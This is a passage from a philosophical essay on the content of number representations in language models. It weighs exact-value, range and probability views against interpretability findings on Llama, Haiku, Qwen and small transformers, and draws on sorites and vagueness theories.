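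If Llama does represent its ignorance, this should affect how it learns. An observer who has seen 100 numbers averaging 500 and another who has seen 1,000 with the same average should predict almost the same spread for the next number. But if that number turns out to be 700, the first observer should raise their estimate of the mean by about 2 and the second by only 0.2. States that produce the same prediction can therefore differ in how much new evidence changes it.

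The number of dots on a screen has no spread of its own, and neither does the number of characters on a line, so a distribution over either could only reflect the observer's uncertainty. The softmax over 150 probes for Haiku's count would then represent Haiku's uncertainty, if it describes anything in Haiku at all. Llama's coded spread of 100 is thus a poor guide to either case.

In a second experiment, Sarfati and colleagues gave Llama 1,000 numbers from a source with a mean of 300, then switched to a source with a mean of 700. Both sources had a standard deviation of 100. The mean of Llama's predictions moved quickly to the new value, but their spread grew and took about 300 tokens to settle back to 100. The extra spread therefore can't be an accurate description of either source.

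It might describe the two sources together. But Llama clearly wasn't behaving like an observer who assumed that all the numbers came from one source. Such an observer would also predict a larger spread after the switch, but would change the mean much more slowly. After 100 numbers from the new source, this observer would expect a mean of about 336 and a standard deviation of about 152.

A less extreme version of the same idea is harder to rule out. Suppose the model still gave the old source a weight of 5%. The mean of its predictions would be 680, which is close to its settled value, but their standard deviation would be 133. A small remaining weight on the old source affects the spread far more than the mean, so a single process could produce both a mean that adjusts quickly and a spread that adjusts slowly.

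That remainder could be a 5% probability that the old source is still active, which would be real uncertainty, or a leftover from averaging over old numbers. Another experiment somewhat favors the first reading. When the source switched back and forth over ten blocks of 1,000 numbers, Llama adapted faster to the later switches. A fixed rate of forgetting wouldn't produce that, but learning from earlier switches that the source can change would. However, an observer who recognized the switch at once and started afresh would be within about 5% of the right spread after 30 numbers, and Llama took several times longer. The widening is better evidence of represented uncertainty than the curve for the spread is, but it doesn't show that Llama's uncertainty is the right size.

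### Belief states in transformers

A prediction of 50% can come entirely from ignorance or entirely from randomness. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) describes a process that shows the difference. The process repeatedly produces a 0, then a 1, then a random digit. An observer starts watching at an unknown point in the cycle.

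If the observer sees 1 and then 0, the next digit is already fixed, but the observer can't tell whether it will be 0 or 1. If the observer sees 0 and then 1, the next digit must be the random one. In both cases the observer should give 0 and 1 a 50% chance each. But the *belief state*, the probability distribution over where the process is in its cycle, is different. It is split evenly between two positions in the first case and gives one position 100% in the second.

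Shai and colleagues trained small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) on tokens produced by hidden Markov processes, which move at random between hidden states. The training data contained only the tokens, not the states. One process had three hidden states, so each belief state, a probability distribution over the hidden states, is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty. An ideal observer's belief states form a fractal in this triangle. A linear map from the transformer's 64-dimensional activations to the triangle reproduced the fractal closely. When the researchers shuffled which belief state went with which activation, the fitted map sent everything to the center, so the fitting method alone did not produce the fractal.

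In another process, many of the 36 belief states lead to the same prediction for the next token. If the transformer tracked only that prediction, it would not need to represent these states differently. But the distances between its representations matched the distances between belief states (R² = 0.95) far better than the distances between predictions (R² = 0.31). The researchers had to combine the activations from all layers to find this, because the last layer lacked the distinctions. This supports the distribution view more strongly than Llama's curves do, since the distributions concern something hidden and not just the next token.

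These transformers were tiny and trained on only one artificial process, so later studies have examined how far the result extends. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, gave sequences from hidden Markov processes to Qwen-3-1.7B, an ordinary pretrained language model. They could decode the ideal observer's belief state from the model's activations, and in later layers they could change its prediction by replacing the part of the activation that carried the belief state. In the earliest layers, decoding worked but replacement had no effect when the task required combining evidence over a long stretch. In OLMo-2-1B, another pretrained model, decoding worked well but replacement failed entirely.

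Dai and colleagues also conclude that pretrained models don't update a belief step by step as the ideal observer does. The models' predictions look more like the result of applying a learned formula to the last few tokens. If so, a decoded belief state may be a good summary of the information available in the model's activations without being a quantity the model updates at each step.

*Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) reports that in several families of models, last-layer representations line up along a direction that tracks how uncertain the next prediction is. Removing this direction in Pythia-410M disrupted the ordering by uncertainty but didn't proportionally impair the model's use of evidence. Information about uncertainty seems to be stored in more than one place, so here too, the direction that shows it most clearly isn't necessarily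 the one the model depends on.

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) used a more natural setting, in which a language model wrote ordinary prose while a hidden variable influenced its choice of words. The variable had eight states arranged in a ring, and it usually stayed in one state for about 20 tokens before moving to a neighboring one. A linear readout from the activations of a small transformer trained on this prose explained 49% of the variance in an ideal observer's beliefs about the variable. The figure was 41% for a second transformer, trained on prose where the variable jumped to any other state at random. Most of the result therefore comes from recognizing each state by its effect on the words, and a small part from knowing how the states follow one another.

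*Stories in Space* (Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues, 2026) studies "beliefs" in language models by measuring average ratings rather than distributions. After each sentence of a story, the researchers asked a model to rate how happy or sad the story was from 0 to 10. They averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the model's probabilities, and found that these averages moved along smooth low-dimensional surfaces as the story went on. A model that put all its probability on 5 would get the same score as one that split it evenly between 0 and 10. The scores also measure how happy a story is, not how likely it is to be happy.

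A network could in principle track a joint distribution over all combinations of several hidden variables. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained transformers on five independent processes whose joint belief state varies in 242 dimensions. The activations came to occupy about 10 dimensions, which is what five separate belief states need. Early in training, the transformers tended to represent the beliefs separately even when the processes were related, which made their predictions somewhat less accurate. The separation seems less clean in pretrained models, where *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models* (2026) found that the subspaces for different variables overlap and share information. If such states do represent distributions, those distributions may leave out how one quantity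 depends on another.

### Where an uncertain state would lie

Jerpelea distinguishes the arrangement of a variable's values from the arrangement of beliefs about it. Haiku's counting curve is an arrangement of values, with one average for each count. Belief states occupy a larger space. In the triangle of Shai, Marzen and colleagues, each corner represents certainty about one hidden state, and the midpoint of each side represents a belief split evenly between the states at its two ends.

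If a model encoded its beliefs about a character count in the same linear way, an activation would lie exactly on the curve through the counts only if the model were certain. An activation representing equal probabilities of 42 and 45 would lie halfway along the straight line between their points, slightly inside the curve. On a helix that makes a full turn every 155 characters, like the one in Llama-3.1-8B, an activation representing a bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of 5 characters would lie about 2% closer to the axis than an activation representing certainty. With a standard deviation of 20, it would lie about 28% closer. Single activations scatter so much that the smaller shift would be hard to detect, but the larger one should be measurable in texts where the model's count is unreliable.

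The same idea suggests another reading of the steering experiment. The point halfway between the average activations for 300 and 700 gave a prediction with the right mean but too much spread, which Sarfati and colleagues treat as a sign that the activation had left the family of normal distributions. If the model encodes beliefs linearly, that point would instead represent a source equally likely to have a mean of 300 or 700. The prediction should then have a standard deviation of about 224 and two separate peaks, at 300 and 700. A single broad peak around 500 would count against this reading.

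## Whether the content is vague as well as imprecise

None of the three views implies that the content is vague, since exact values, ranges and probabilities can all be sharply defined. But "about 45 dots" seems to have borderline cases, perhaps 51 or 52 dots.

Imprecision and vagueness can vary independently. "20 to 90 dots" is very imprecise but not vague. "Within a dot or so of 45" is fairly precise but vague, because 47 dots is a borderline case. So evidence that the content of a point on a number manifold covers a wide range of numbers is not by itself evidence that the content is vague.

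Gemel and Quinon, in *The Approximate Numbers System and the Treatment of Vagueness in Conceptual Spaces*, move too quickly from imprecision to vagueness. They say the approximate number system's representations have blurred boundaries, so it isn't clear whether the scope of 45 includes 39 or stops at 40. Their main reason is that people confuse neighboring numbers. Someone estimating the leaves on two trees, one with 100 and one with 103, would probably say "100" for both. But noise could produce that answer even if "100" meant exactly 100 and was wrong about the second tree.

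### Counting the spots on a hen

A better test is whether the unclarity remains once we know all the relevant facts. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science compares "Mary has 11 siblings" with "Mary has many siblings". Counting Mary's siblings settles whether the first sentence is true, but it may not settle the second.

A recent argument for vague perception applies a test of this kind to experiences. Suppose you glance at a speckled hen and it looks to have about 50 spots, and then you count 57. You now know everything relevant about the hen, but you may still be unable to say whether your first impression was accurate. If no further investigation could settle this, the impression has a characteristic mark of vagueness. The same applies to impressions of where a blurry edge lies and of colors in dim light.

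Philosophers have long used the speckled hen to discuss how someone can see many speckles without seeing how many there are. In *Visual indeterminacy and the puzzle of the speckled hen*, Munton argues that vision often picks up general properties without more specific ones. This supports the view that the content is imprecise. The counting test is meant to show that the content is also vague, meaning that it has borderline cases.

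But the test works less well for brain states than for words. Someone who thinks the contents are exact can say that the impression represented exactly 50 spots and was wrong, while someone who thinks they are sharp ranges can say that it represented 40 to 60 and was right. Both would explain your hesitation as ignorance of what your own state represents. The same problem arises with Claude 3.5 Haiku. We can count 47 characters on a line and still not know whether an activation typical of 45 was accurate, but this may only be because we lack a theory of what the activation represents.

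### One more dot

Borderline cases lead to the *sorites* paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) gives the classic version. One grain of wheat doesn't make a heap, and adding a single grain never turns a non-heap into a heap, so a million grains don't make a heap either.

We can build the same argument for a number manifold. Take the point where 45 dots usually put a viewer, keep it fixed, and add dots to the display:

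1. The state is accurate of 45 dots.
2. For every number *n* from 45 up, if the state is accurate of *n* dots, it is accurate of *n* + 1 dots.
3. Therefore, the state is accurate of 1,000 dots.

In *Representationalism and the Problem of Vagueness*, Perkins and Bayne construct a series like this for color. A woman called Avril looks at a dark red canvas. In each successive scenario the canvas is a very slightly different shade, until it is bright orange, but her experience never changes. In another version, the canvas moves by a thousandth of a millimeter at a time until it is a meter away. Researchers could do something similar with a language model by copying one activation into texts with more and more characters since the last line break.

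The second premise requires only that one extra dot is too small a difference to affect whether the state is accurate. It doesn't require that people be unable to tell *n* dots from *n* + 1, because the state stays the same throughout the series and nobody has to tell two displays apart. Sanford and Halberda's finding that people have some sensitivity to the difference between 50 and 51 therefore doesn't undermine the premise.

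The premise is plausible if the content is "about 45". If the content is "exactly 45", the premise fails at the first step, and if it is "40 to 50", the premise fails at 50. The premise is also less plausible for small numbers. Going from three dots to four adds a third to the total, and no smaller step is possible. With a continuous magnitude such as length, we can always make the steps smaller.

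Anyone who thinks the content is "about 45" needs another way to resist the conclusion. Epistemicists hold that vague terms have sharp boundaries that we can't discover. On their account, the second premise is false at one particular number, say 52, so the state's content has a precise upper limit that we can't know. Timothy Williamson, a prominent epistemicist, thinks the boundaries of a word depend on how people are disposed to use it. We don't know all of those dispositions or how they determine the boundaries. Haiku's dispositions are easier to learn, because researchers can record its activations and test its responses to as many texts as they like. But it is just as hard to know how those dispositions determine content, because nobody has a formula for deriving content from the responses.

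Supervaluationists think that a vague term has many acceptable precise interpretations and that nothing settles which is the right one. Suppose the range could acceptably extend anywhere from 10% to 20% on either side of 45. The narrowest range covers 41 to 49 dots and the widest covers 36 to 54. The state is accurate of 47 dots, which every range includes, inaccurate of 60, which none does, and borderline for 52, which only some include. On this view, the second premise is false because every acceptable range has a last number. But the ranges end in different places, so we can't say of any particular number that it is the last number in the range. Critics find it odd to say that there is a last number when we can't say this of any particular one.

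On this account, the borderline region grows with the number. A state at 4 has no borderline cases, while a state at 10 has two, 8 and 12 dots.

Others think that truth comes in degrees. Suppose the state is fully accurate up to 50 dots and loses a tenth of its accuracy with each dot after that, reaching zero at 60. On a standard way of calculating degrees of truth, every step in the argument is at least 90% true, but the small shortfalls add up and the conclusion is completely false. A point's content would then be a curve that gives a degree of accuracy for each number. The particular values are hard to justify, since it isn't clear why 52 dots should get 0.8 rather than 0.7.

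This account also has a sharp boundary at 50, where the state stops being fully accurate. Philosophers call this problem higher-order vagueness, and supervaluationists face it too, because the limits of 10% and 20% are sharp. It also arises for Gemel and Quinon's model, which represents each number by a region in an abstract space, with thick borders between regions for the borderline cases. Two regions are neighbors if the ratio of their numbers differs from 1 by at most about 0.1, so 33 has six neighbors, from 30 to 36. Experiments are supposed to set the exact cut-off, but it would be sharp wherever it fell, and so would the edges of the thick borders.

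None of these theories shows that a point on a number manifold has vague content. They explain what borderline cases would consist in if the content had any. Supervaluationism adds the least to the range view, because it uses the same sharp ranges and leaves open which of them is correct.

### Do probabilities remove the vagueness?

The distribution view does not avoid the paradox, even though a curve that falls smoothly has no edge. Suppose a state assigns a probability of about 10% to 42 dots, 6% to 46 and 1.3% to 50. To judge whether the state was accurate, yes or no, we must choose how much probability the true number has to have received. With a threshold of 5%, the state is accurate if there are 38 to 46 dots, and with a threshold of 1%, if there are 34 to 50. Nothing in the curve determines which threshold to use, so there are still borderline cases.

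The same thing happens with image classifiers. As the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out, a classifier's probabilities don't by themselves settle whether a plant belongs to a category. We also need a threshold, and where we should set it depends partly on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

If we score the state's accuracy by degree instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict, we don't need a threshold. A system doesn't need an accuracy threshold to act either, since Haiku can use its probabilities to decide whether to break a line without anyone classing its estimate as accurate or inaccurate. Probabilities may therefore avoid the vagueness, unless we insist on a yes-or-no verdict, in which case they move it to the threshold.

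These probabilities behave differently from degrees of truth. The probabilities of all the numbers must add up to 100%, because only one number of dots can be correct. Degrees of truth needn't add up to a fixed total, since "about 42" can be completely true of 41, 42 and 43 dots. If a state gives 42 dots a probability of 10% and gives no other number a higher probability, it is more than 10% accurate when there are 42 dots.

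A smooth curve in people's behavior is even weaker evidence. In 1907, the mathematician Émile Borel suggested replacing the sharp cut-off for a vague word with a smooth curve. The encyclopedia illustrates this with "tall". If the threshold varies around 180 centimeters with a standard deviation of 5, a man of 185 centimeters counts as tall 84% of the time. But we get the same curve if the threshold is always 180 and people misjudge heights with a standard deviation of 5. If we measured everyone, the errors in judging height would disappear and leave a sharp step at 180, while a varying threshold would still give a smooth curve.

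Some theories do trace vagueness to errors of this kind. Égré and Spector (2024), in *Explaining vague language*, list limited powers of discrimination among the standard explanations for why words like "large" are vague. Parameswaran and Lambie-Hanson (2025), in *Imperfect perception and vagueness*, model a speaker who communicates clearly about the world as they perceive it, but perceives it imperfectly. Listeners can then draw only probable conclusions about the actual world, and Parameswaran and Lambie-Hanson treat this as vagueness.

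We could describe a noisy number state in the same way, as a sharp report on an internal estimate that only roughly matches the number of dots. But this doesn't give the report itself borderline cases. If the state means "at least 45" and there are 44 dots, the state is wrong, even if the error is understandable.

### Vague content and conscious experience

Du uses "vague" for experiences in which things look unclear. For example, the edges of a clock's hour hand look blurred to a short-sighted person without glasses, and a scarlet cup at the edge of vision looks red but no particular shade of red. Such an experience might have no borderline cases, because it could represent a range of shades with sharp limits. So Du's criticisms of other accounts don't show whether content is vague in the sense that matters for the sorites paradox.

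Du sets three requirements for an account of unclear experiences. It should be consistent with "laws of appearance", which Du adapts from the philosopher Adam Pautz. Under these laws, a surface can't look both pure blue and pure green, can't look "either blue or green", and can't look "not blue". The account should also explain why a blurry view of a sharp photograph can look like a sharp view of a blurry one. Finally, it should allow for the difference between blurry vision, which puts halos around edges, and peripheral vision, which doesn't.

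Du argues that the perceptual confidence view fails all three requirements. Suppose someone who can see only black and white has a blurry view of a surface, with some confidence that it is black and some that it is white. If those two possibilities have probabilities, then by the rules of probability, "black or white" and "not black" must have them too. But according to the laws of appearance, nothing can look either of those ways.

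In Du's view, the determinable account fails the second and third requirements. On this account, a blurry view of a sharp photograph attributes unspecific properties to sharp contours, while a sharp view of a blurry photograph attributes specific properties to fuzzy contours, so it is unclear why the two should look alike. The account also has only one kind of unspecific content, so it can't explain how blurry vision differs from peripheral vision. Du still uses determinable properties to explain peripheral vision, and objects only to using them for everything. Others are more hopeful about uncertainty. *Uncertainty in Blurry Vision* (2024) explains blurry experiences, including their borderline elements and lack of boundaries, in terms of attitudes of uncertainty.

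Only the argument about probabilities has an obvious counterpart in a network, and there it is weak. If a network assigned a probability to each count from 1 to 150, we could find the probability of "42 or 43" by adding the probabilities of 42 and 43, so the network wouldn't also need a state that represented "42 or 43". A defender of perceptual confidence could make the same reply about "black or white".

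Perkins and Bayne do have borderline cases in mind. They assume a popular form of supervaluationism on which there are no vague properties, only many precise ones. When a representation is vague, it is unsettled which precise properties it attributes. They argue that when Avril's experience of the canvas is neither clearly accurate nor clearly inaccurate, her perceptual representation is vague, because there is no single range of colors that she definitely attributes to the canvas. They also argue that her consciousness is precise. Having a certain kind of experience is itself a property, so if all properties are precise, she either definitely has it or definitely doesn't.

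These consequences conflict with *representationalism*, the theory that what an experience is like goes together with what it represents:

1. Avril's experience has a certain overall character. If representationalism is definitely true, there is some complex property such that, definitely, an experience has this character exactly when it attributes that property.
2. Because consciousness is precise, Avril's experience definitely has this character.
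3. So Avril definitely attributes the complex property to what she sees.
4. This property must include a color, or it wouldn't determine how the canvas looks to her. But there is no color that she definitely attributes to the canvas.

Representationalists could respond to the proof by accepting vague properties, since Avril might then definitely attribute a vague color. Perkins's *Vagueness and the Philosophy of Perception* (2012) argues against this option. They could also say that their theory is true but not definitely true, which Perkins and Bayne find mysterious. One could also object that the proof applies "definitely" to claims about the properties themselves, when it should apply only to sentences if there are no vague properties.

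The claim that consciousness is precise is also controversial. Schwitzgebel's *Borderline consciousness* argues that there are borderline cases of being conscious, and distinguishes this from the more modest claim that conscious experiences can have vague contents.

The series of canvases and the claim that perceptual representation is vague concern only content, so we can set consciousness aside when we turn to language models. If it is unsettled for some lines of text whether an activation is accurate, the same supervaluationist reasoning implies that no single range of counts is definitely the activation's content.

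### When it is unsettled which content a state has

Perkins and Bayne's assumptions turn vague content into unsettled content. It is unsettled whether the state represents "41 to 49", "36 to 54" or something in between, each with sharp boundaries, rather than settled that it represents "about 45", which has blurred boundaries. Both descriptions can have the same implications for every display, so checking when the state is accurate won't distinguish them. Anyone who rejects vague properties will say the two descriptions are equivalent.

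But a state's content can be unsettled without being vague. For example, it might be unsettled whether a state represents the number of dots or the total area they cover. A display of 45 tiny dots could then make the state accurate on one interpretation and inaccurate on the other, without being a borderline case of either. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science makes a similar distinction for words. The precise interpretations of "tall", such as "taller than 185 cm" and "taller than 186 cm", are close together, whereas the two meanings of "bat" are unrelated. Likewise, unsettled content can explain vagueness only if the possible contents are close together.

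The precise-value view faces its own sorites paradox about what points represent. If a point on Haiku's counting curve represents exactly 42 characters, then surely a point slightly farther along does too. Repeating this reasoning enough times leads to the conclusion that the point typical of 43 also represents exactly 42. An epistemicist would say that there is a sharp boundary somewhere between the two points. A supervaluationist would say that it is unsettled whether points in some region between them represent exactly 42 or exactly 43.

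Even in that region, the content would differ from "about 42", which is clearly accurate of a line with 42 characters. Lines with 42 or 43 characters would be borderline cases, and the state would be inaccurate of every other line, so it wouldn't be clearly accurate of any line.

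## What could fix how finely a point represents

The contents "exactly 42", "40 to 44" and "34 to 50" differ in *grain*, meaning how finely they divide up the possible values. A point's location on a curve doesn't reveal its grain, and nothing so far explains why the range view's width *k* should have any particular value. Philosophers have general theories of what gives a state its content, so we can ask what each implies about the grain of one example, the activation that Claude 3.5 Haiku typically has when a line contains 42 characters.

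### What the state indicates

Informational theories derive content from what a state indicates, as smoke indicates fire. In Brian Skyrms's version, a signal's content is how it changes the probability of each state of the world. Suppose that counts from 1 to 150 are equally common, and that the true counts that produce Haiku's activation have a standard deviation of 5, in line with the probes' error. The activation then raises the probability of 42 from 0.67% to about 8% and makes 60 about 55 times less likely than it was before. On this view, the content is something like a probability distribution.

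We could also look for the range that the state reliably indicates. A range that has to contain the true count half the time runs from 39 to 45, and one that has to contain it 95% of the time runs from 32 to 52. But this replaces the unexplained *k* with an unexplained standard of reliability. In 1981 Fred Dretske proposed the strictest standard, on which a signal carries the information that something is so only if the signal makes it certain. By that standard, if errors are normally distributed, the activation would indicate only that the count is between 1 and 150.

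How finely a point represents also depends on which texts Haiku reads. If the counts in those texts were clustered around 42 with a standard deviation of 5, the same activation would narrow them to a standard deviation of 3.5. So the content could become finer without any change inside Haiku. An informational theorist can avoid this by choosing one set of texts, such as the training data, as the standard, but needs a reason for that choice.

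Informational theories also have trouble explaining how a state can misrepresent. *Propositional content in signalling systems* argues that Skyrms's theory shares this problem, and proposes that a signal's content is the information it would carry at the nearest separating equilibrium, a stable pattern of signaling in which different situations get different signals. For counts, this proposal favors exact values, because a signal used only for 42 would indicate exactly 42. But if noise makes such a pattern unattainable, even the best signals will overlap, and it is unclear what the proposal then implies.

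A coarse representation need not be a defect. Martínez (2025), in *The information-processing perspective on representation*, argues that representations trade off the resources needed to send and store signals, the signals' fidelity, and the computation needed to encode and decode them. Identifying one of 150 equally likely counts takes about 7.2 bits, while identifying only which block of ten the count falls in takes 3.9. Whether saving those bits is worthwhile depends on how much harm the lost detail does, which in line breaking depends on what later layers do with the count.

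### What the readout needs

Other theories make content depend on use. *Neural Signaling of Probabilistic Vectors* (2022) argues, against Skyrms, that a pattern of firing represents a probability distribution because of how later processing uses its information to produce successful behavior. *Representation in Cognitive Science* (Shea 2018) bases content on the correlations that directly explain how a system performs its functions, which may come from evolution or learning.

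Clarke (2023), in *Compositionality and constituent structure in the analogue mind*, gives an example in which a system's function determines how finely it represents. People keep score at a football match by pouring a glass of water into a team's bucket for each goal. Each glass holds 250 milliliters, so 1,500 milliliters represent six goals. A little extra water in a bucket doesn't mean that the team has scored 3.2 goals, because the system's function is to represent whole goals.

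Clarke also supposes that the glasses vary, holding anywhere from 200 to 300 milliliters. A bucket with 850 milliliters could then result from three or four goals. On an informational theory, it indicates "three or four". If its function is to give the score, it represents exactly three, because 850 is closer to 750 than to 1,000, though it may be wrong. But if people use the buckets only to see who won, the fuller bucket just has to belong to the winner, and no bucket has to represent an exact score.

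Line breaking has the same feature. In the aluminum example, where the limit is 50 characters, the readout needs only the information that the count is at least 42, and confusing 42 with 49 would not affect the decision. If the next word were "tin", which needs four characters, the readout would need the information that the count is at most 46. The content the readout needs depends on the next word, and in neither case is it "exactly 42" or "about 42".

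The effect of an error also varies. Suppose the next word is equally likely to need any number of characters from 2 to 13, and Haiku overestimates the current line's character count by three. With 8 characters left on the line, it will wrongly break before words that need 6, 7 or 8, which is a quarter of the possible lengths. With 20 characters left, the error makes no difference. A count of 42 leaves 8 characters in a text with 50-character lines and 58 in one with 100-character lines. The same point would therefore have a fine grain in the first text and a coarse grain in the second.

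Even within one text, different readouts need the count to be precise in different ranges. Gurnee and colleagues found that, among the heads that compare Haiku's count with the line width, head 0's output varies most when 0 to 10 or 15 to 20 characters remain, head 1's when 10 to 20 remain, and head 2's when 5 to 15 remain. With 8 characters left, a small change in the count has a large effect on heads 0 and 2 and a much smaller one on head 1.

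If we accept that a point has a different content for each readout, the same state could be accurate for one head and inaccurate for another, and there would be no single answer to what the point represents.

Shea's account of number suggests another reply. The parietal cortex seems to use the same register for the number of dots, flashes or tones, while something else records what kind of item they are. Shea argues that the register represents number in all its uses, because this best explains how people compare dots with tones. Similarly, Haiku's curve could represent the character count for every head, with the line width and the next word represented elsewhere.

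This gives the point a common subject matter but doesn't settle how finely the point represents it. In a footnote, Shea leaves open two options for the number register. Several of its states might represent the same whole number, or each state might approximately represent a magnitude that need not be whole, with accuracy coming in degrees. On the first option, every point on a stretch of Haiku's curve would mean "exactly 42". On the second, a point could represent 42.4 and be slightly inaccurate for a line with 42 characters.

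The uses together may settle more than any one of them. The word "aluminum" makes the difference between 41 and 42 characters matter, and a word one character shorter would do the same for 42 and 43. Across all line widths and words, the difference between any two neighboring counts matters in some case, as Gurnee and colleagues note when explaining why the curve needs so much resolution. Only an exact count would serve all of these uses, which is a good argument for the precise-value view. But the early layers aren't accurate enough to supply one. With a standard deviation of 5, an activation that represented an exact count would be wrong more than nine times out of ten.

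Defenders of a single content can also treat each head's output as a separate vehicle. These outputs represent how many characters remain, not how many have passed, and they can differ in grain without making the original point's content relative to a readout. This seems the best reply to the problem of the three heads, but it doesn't help with texts of different widths, where a defender still has to combine the uses or choose among them.

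In *Content is pragmatic*, Egan argues that Shea's theory yields determinate contents only through pragmatic considerations, and that explanations in cognitive science don't strictly need content. On this view, we would choose how finely a point represents. We might say that the point represents 42 when explaining why Haiku broke a line, and about 42 when explaining a probe's errors, without supposing that only one is correct.

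### What the arrangement fixes

Structural theories start from how a whole set of states is arranged. Artiga (2026) defines a structural representation as a mechanism that accomplishes a task by using a structural correspondence between a set of vehicles and a target domain, but doubts that the concept can play the theoretical role others want it to. A number manifold seems a natural example. Mapping each position on the curve to a number gives each point an exact value.

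A correspondence alone doesn't determine content, because correspondences are too easy to find. Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes, and Shea notes that we can map the three calls onto how high off the ground these predators usually are. But the monkeys don't use any relation between the calls, so the calls don't represent height. Shea holds that a correspondence determines content only if later processing is systematically sensitive to the relation between the vehicles, and if the corresponding relation in the world matters for the system's functions.

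Suppose that a system does use the order of five points along a curve. Here are their average positions and two ways of mapping them to numbers:

| Point | Position (mm) | Mapping 1 | Mapping 2 | Position that would fit mapping 2 (mm) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 20 | 18 | 8 |
| C | 20 | 30 | 28 | 18 |
| D | 30 | 40 | 39 | 29 |
| E | 40 | 50 | 50 | 40 |

Both mappings preserve order, and any other increasing series of numbers would too. A decreasing series would also preserve order if the code ran in reverse, as in a version of Clarke's buckets where people remove a glass of water for each goal. Preserving relative distance is a stricter requirement. Only mapping 1 meets it, because its numbers are evenly spaced, like the points.

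Even relative distance doesn't determine which numbers the points represent. The series 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 is also evenly spaced, so something outside the arrangement has to fix the scale and the starting point. The obvious candidate is the points' correlation with actual quantities, which brings back informational considerations. In the table, we can suppose that these correlations tie A to 10 and E to 50.

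Single activations are scattered around these averages. Suppose the scatter has a standard deviation of 5 millimeters. Mapping 2 misses the average positions by at most 2 millimeters, which is less than half of that. One activation from each point, landing exactly at its average position, would favor mapping 1 by odds of only about 1.2 to 1. Averaging a hundred activations for each point would raise the odds to tens of millions to one, so researchers can tell the mappings apart. But the system has to act on one activation at a time, and for most purposes it would do about as well with either mapping.

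The result also depends on how we measure distance. If the curve were an arc of a circle with a radius of 20 millimeters, C would be halfway from A to E along the curve, but its straight-line distance from A would be 57% of the straight-line distance from A to E. With straight-line distances, C would represent about 33 instead of 30. On Shea's account, the right measure is whichever one later processing is sensitive to, so we can't find it from the curve alone.

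The mapped values also don't have to be exact. We could map the five points to "8 to 12", "16 to 24", "24 to 36", "32 to 48" and "40 to 60". These ranges come in the same order as the points, and their midpoints are evenly spaced. The structural route leads to exact values only if we have already chosen to map the points to single numbers rather than ranges.

### How Qwen compares two numbers

In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (September 2026), Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues looked for the relation that a language model actually uses to compare numbers. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct pairs of two-digit numbers and asked for the larger one. The model's activations for numbers lie on a curved manifold, and the researchers tested whether the comparison uses the curve or only position along a straight direction.

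In one test, researchers ran Qwen on 99 and 61, then on 12 and 61. During the second run, they replaced the component of 12's activation along a single direction with the corresponding component from 99. Qwen then gave 12 as the maximum, so the swap changed which of the two numbers was treated as larger without changing 12 to 99 in the answer. The swap had this effect in 94% of 400 such tests. The component along this direction grows roughly with the logarithm of the number.

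An attention head copies this information to the position of the second number, which has its own, almost perpendicular direction. Together, the two components give a point on a plane. Some neurons in the next layer compare the numbers only within limited ranges, and neurons in the layer after that combine the results into one answer. Comparison therefore seems to need much less than the full curve, whereas Haiku's line breaking responds to shifts along a curve in six dimensions.

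When the researchers transferred the whole activation from the second number in "55 and 70" to the second number in "55 and 33", Qwen answered 30, combining the first digit of 33 with the last digit of 70. Across all such transfers, the first digit was as expected 98% of the time, but the whole number was as expected only 11.5% of the time. When they transferred only the second number's magnitude direction, the whole number was as expected 78.5% of the time. The last digit must therefore depend largely on other parts of the activation.

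That looks like a separation between magnitude and identity, but the study doesn't show that the magnitude is approximate. The numbers in these tests were at least 10 apart and had different first digits, so a component that meant only "in the fifties" could have passed many of them, as could one that meant "exactly 53". Qwen correctly compared every pair of distinct two-digit numbers, including neighbors such as 50 and 51, but the researchers didn't test whether it uses the same direction to do so. They also claim only that changing these directions is enough to change the answer, not that Qwen needs them.

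### Order and identity in a small network

In a November study, *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations*, Hindupur, Fel and Ba (2026) tested neighboring numbers in a much simpler system, a network with one attention layer. They trained it on lists of 100 numbers from 1 to 1,000, and after each number it had to name the largest so far. Four versions, trained from different starting points, averaged 99.97% accuracy.

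The task requires both comparing numbers and naming them. The researchers proved that the most economical code for comparison puts all the numbers on a ray from the origin, with larger numbers farther out. But the network can't name numbers from such a code. If number *i* is at distance a(i) along a direction **p**, and output *j* has a vector **U**(j), then

score of output j = a(i) × (**p** · **U**(j))

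Changing *i* multiplies every score by the same positive factor, so the same output always scores highest. To name the numbers, the network needs their representations to differ in some other way. A straight line that misses the origin would be enough, so the code doesn't have to be curved.

The trained networks used both kinds of structure. Their *order component*, the position along the direction in which the numbers' vectors varied most, accounted for 70% of the variance. The *readout component* is everything at right angles to that direction.

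One experiment swapped the two components separately. Suppose a list contains 300, and we replace part of its vector with the corresponding part of the vector for 700. If we replace only the order component, the network should keep answering 300 even after 500 appears. If we replace only the readout component, it should answer 700 until 500 appears. Swapping the order component changed the outcome of the comparison at 40% of the relevant positions and the name in under 1%. Swapping the readout component changed the name at 92% and the comparison in under 3%. The order swap failed mostly when the competing numbers were close together, because the network then divided its attention between them.

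The researchers also tested every pair of numbers in both orders. When the larger number came first, the network was right 98.8% of the time overall but only 56% for neighbors such as 500 and 501. The order component often puts neighbors in the wrong order. Yet for more than 99.9% of pairs, the readout component alone was enough to identify the number the network should name.

In this network, different components carry a number's exact identity and a less precise indication of its order. The order component could still be assigning exact values that are slightly wrong, rather than representing a range, because each number has one fixed vector with no scatter. The errors also don't follow Weber's law, which predicts higher accuracy for neighboring numbers when they are small, because their ratio is larger. When the larger neighbor came first, accuracy was 36% if that number was below 334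 and 85% if it was above 666. Small numbers were rarely the largest so far in the training lists, and the network almost always erred by giving the smaller number of the pair.

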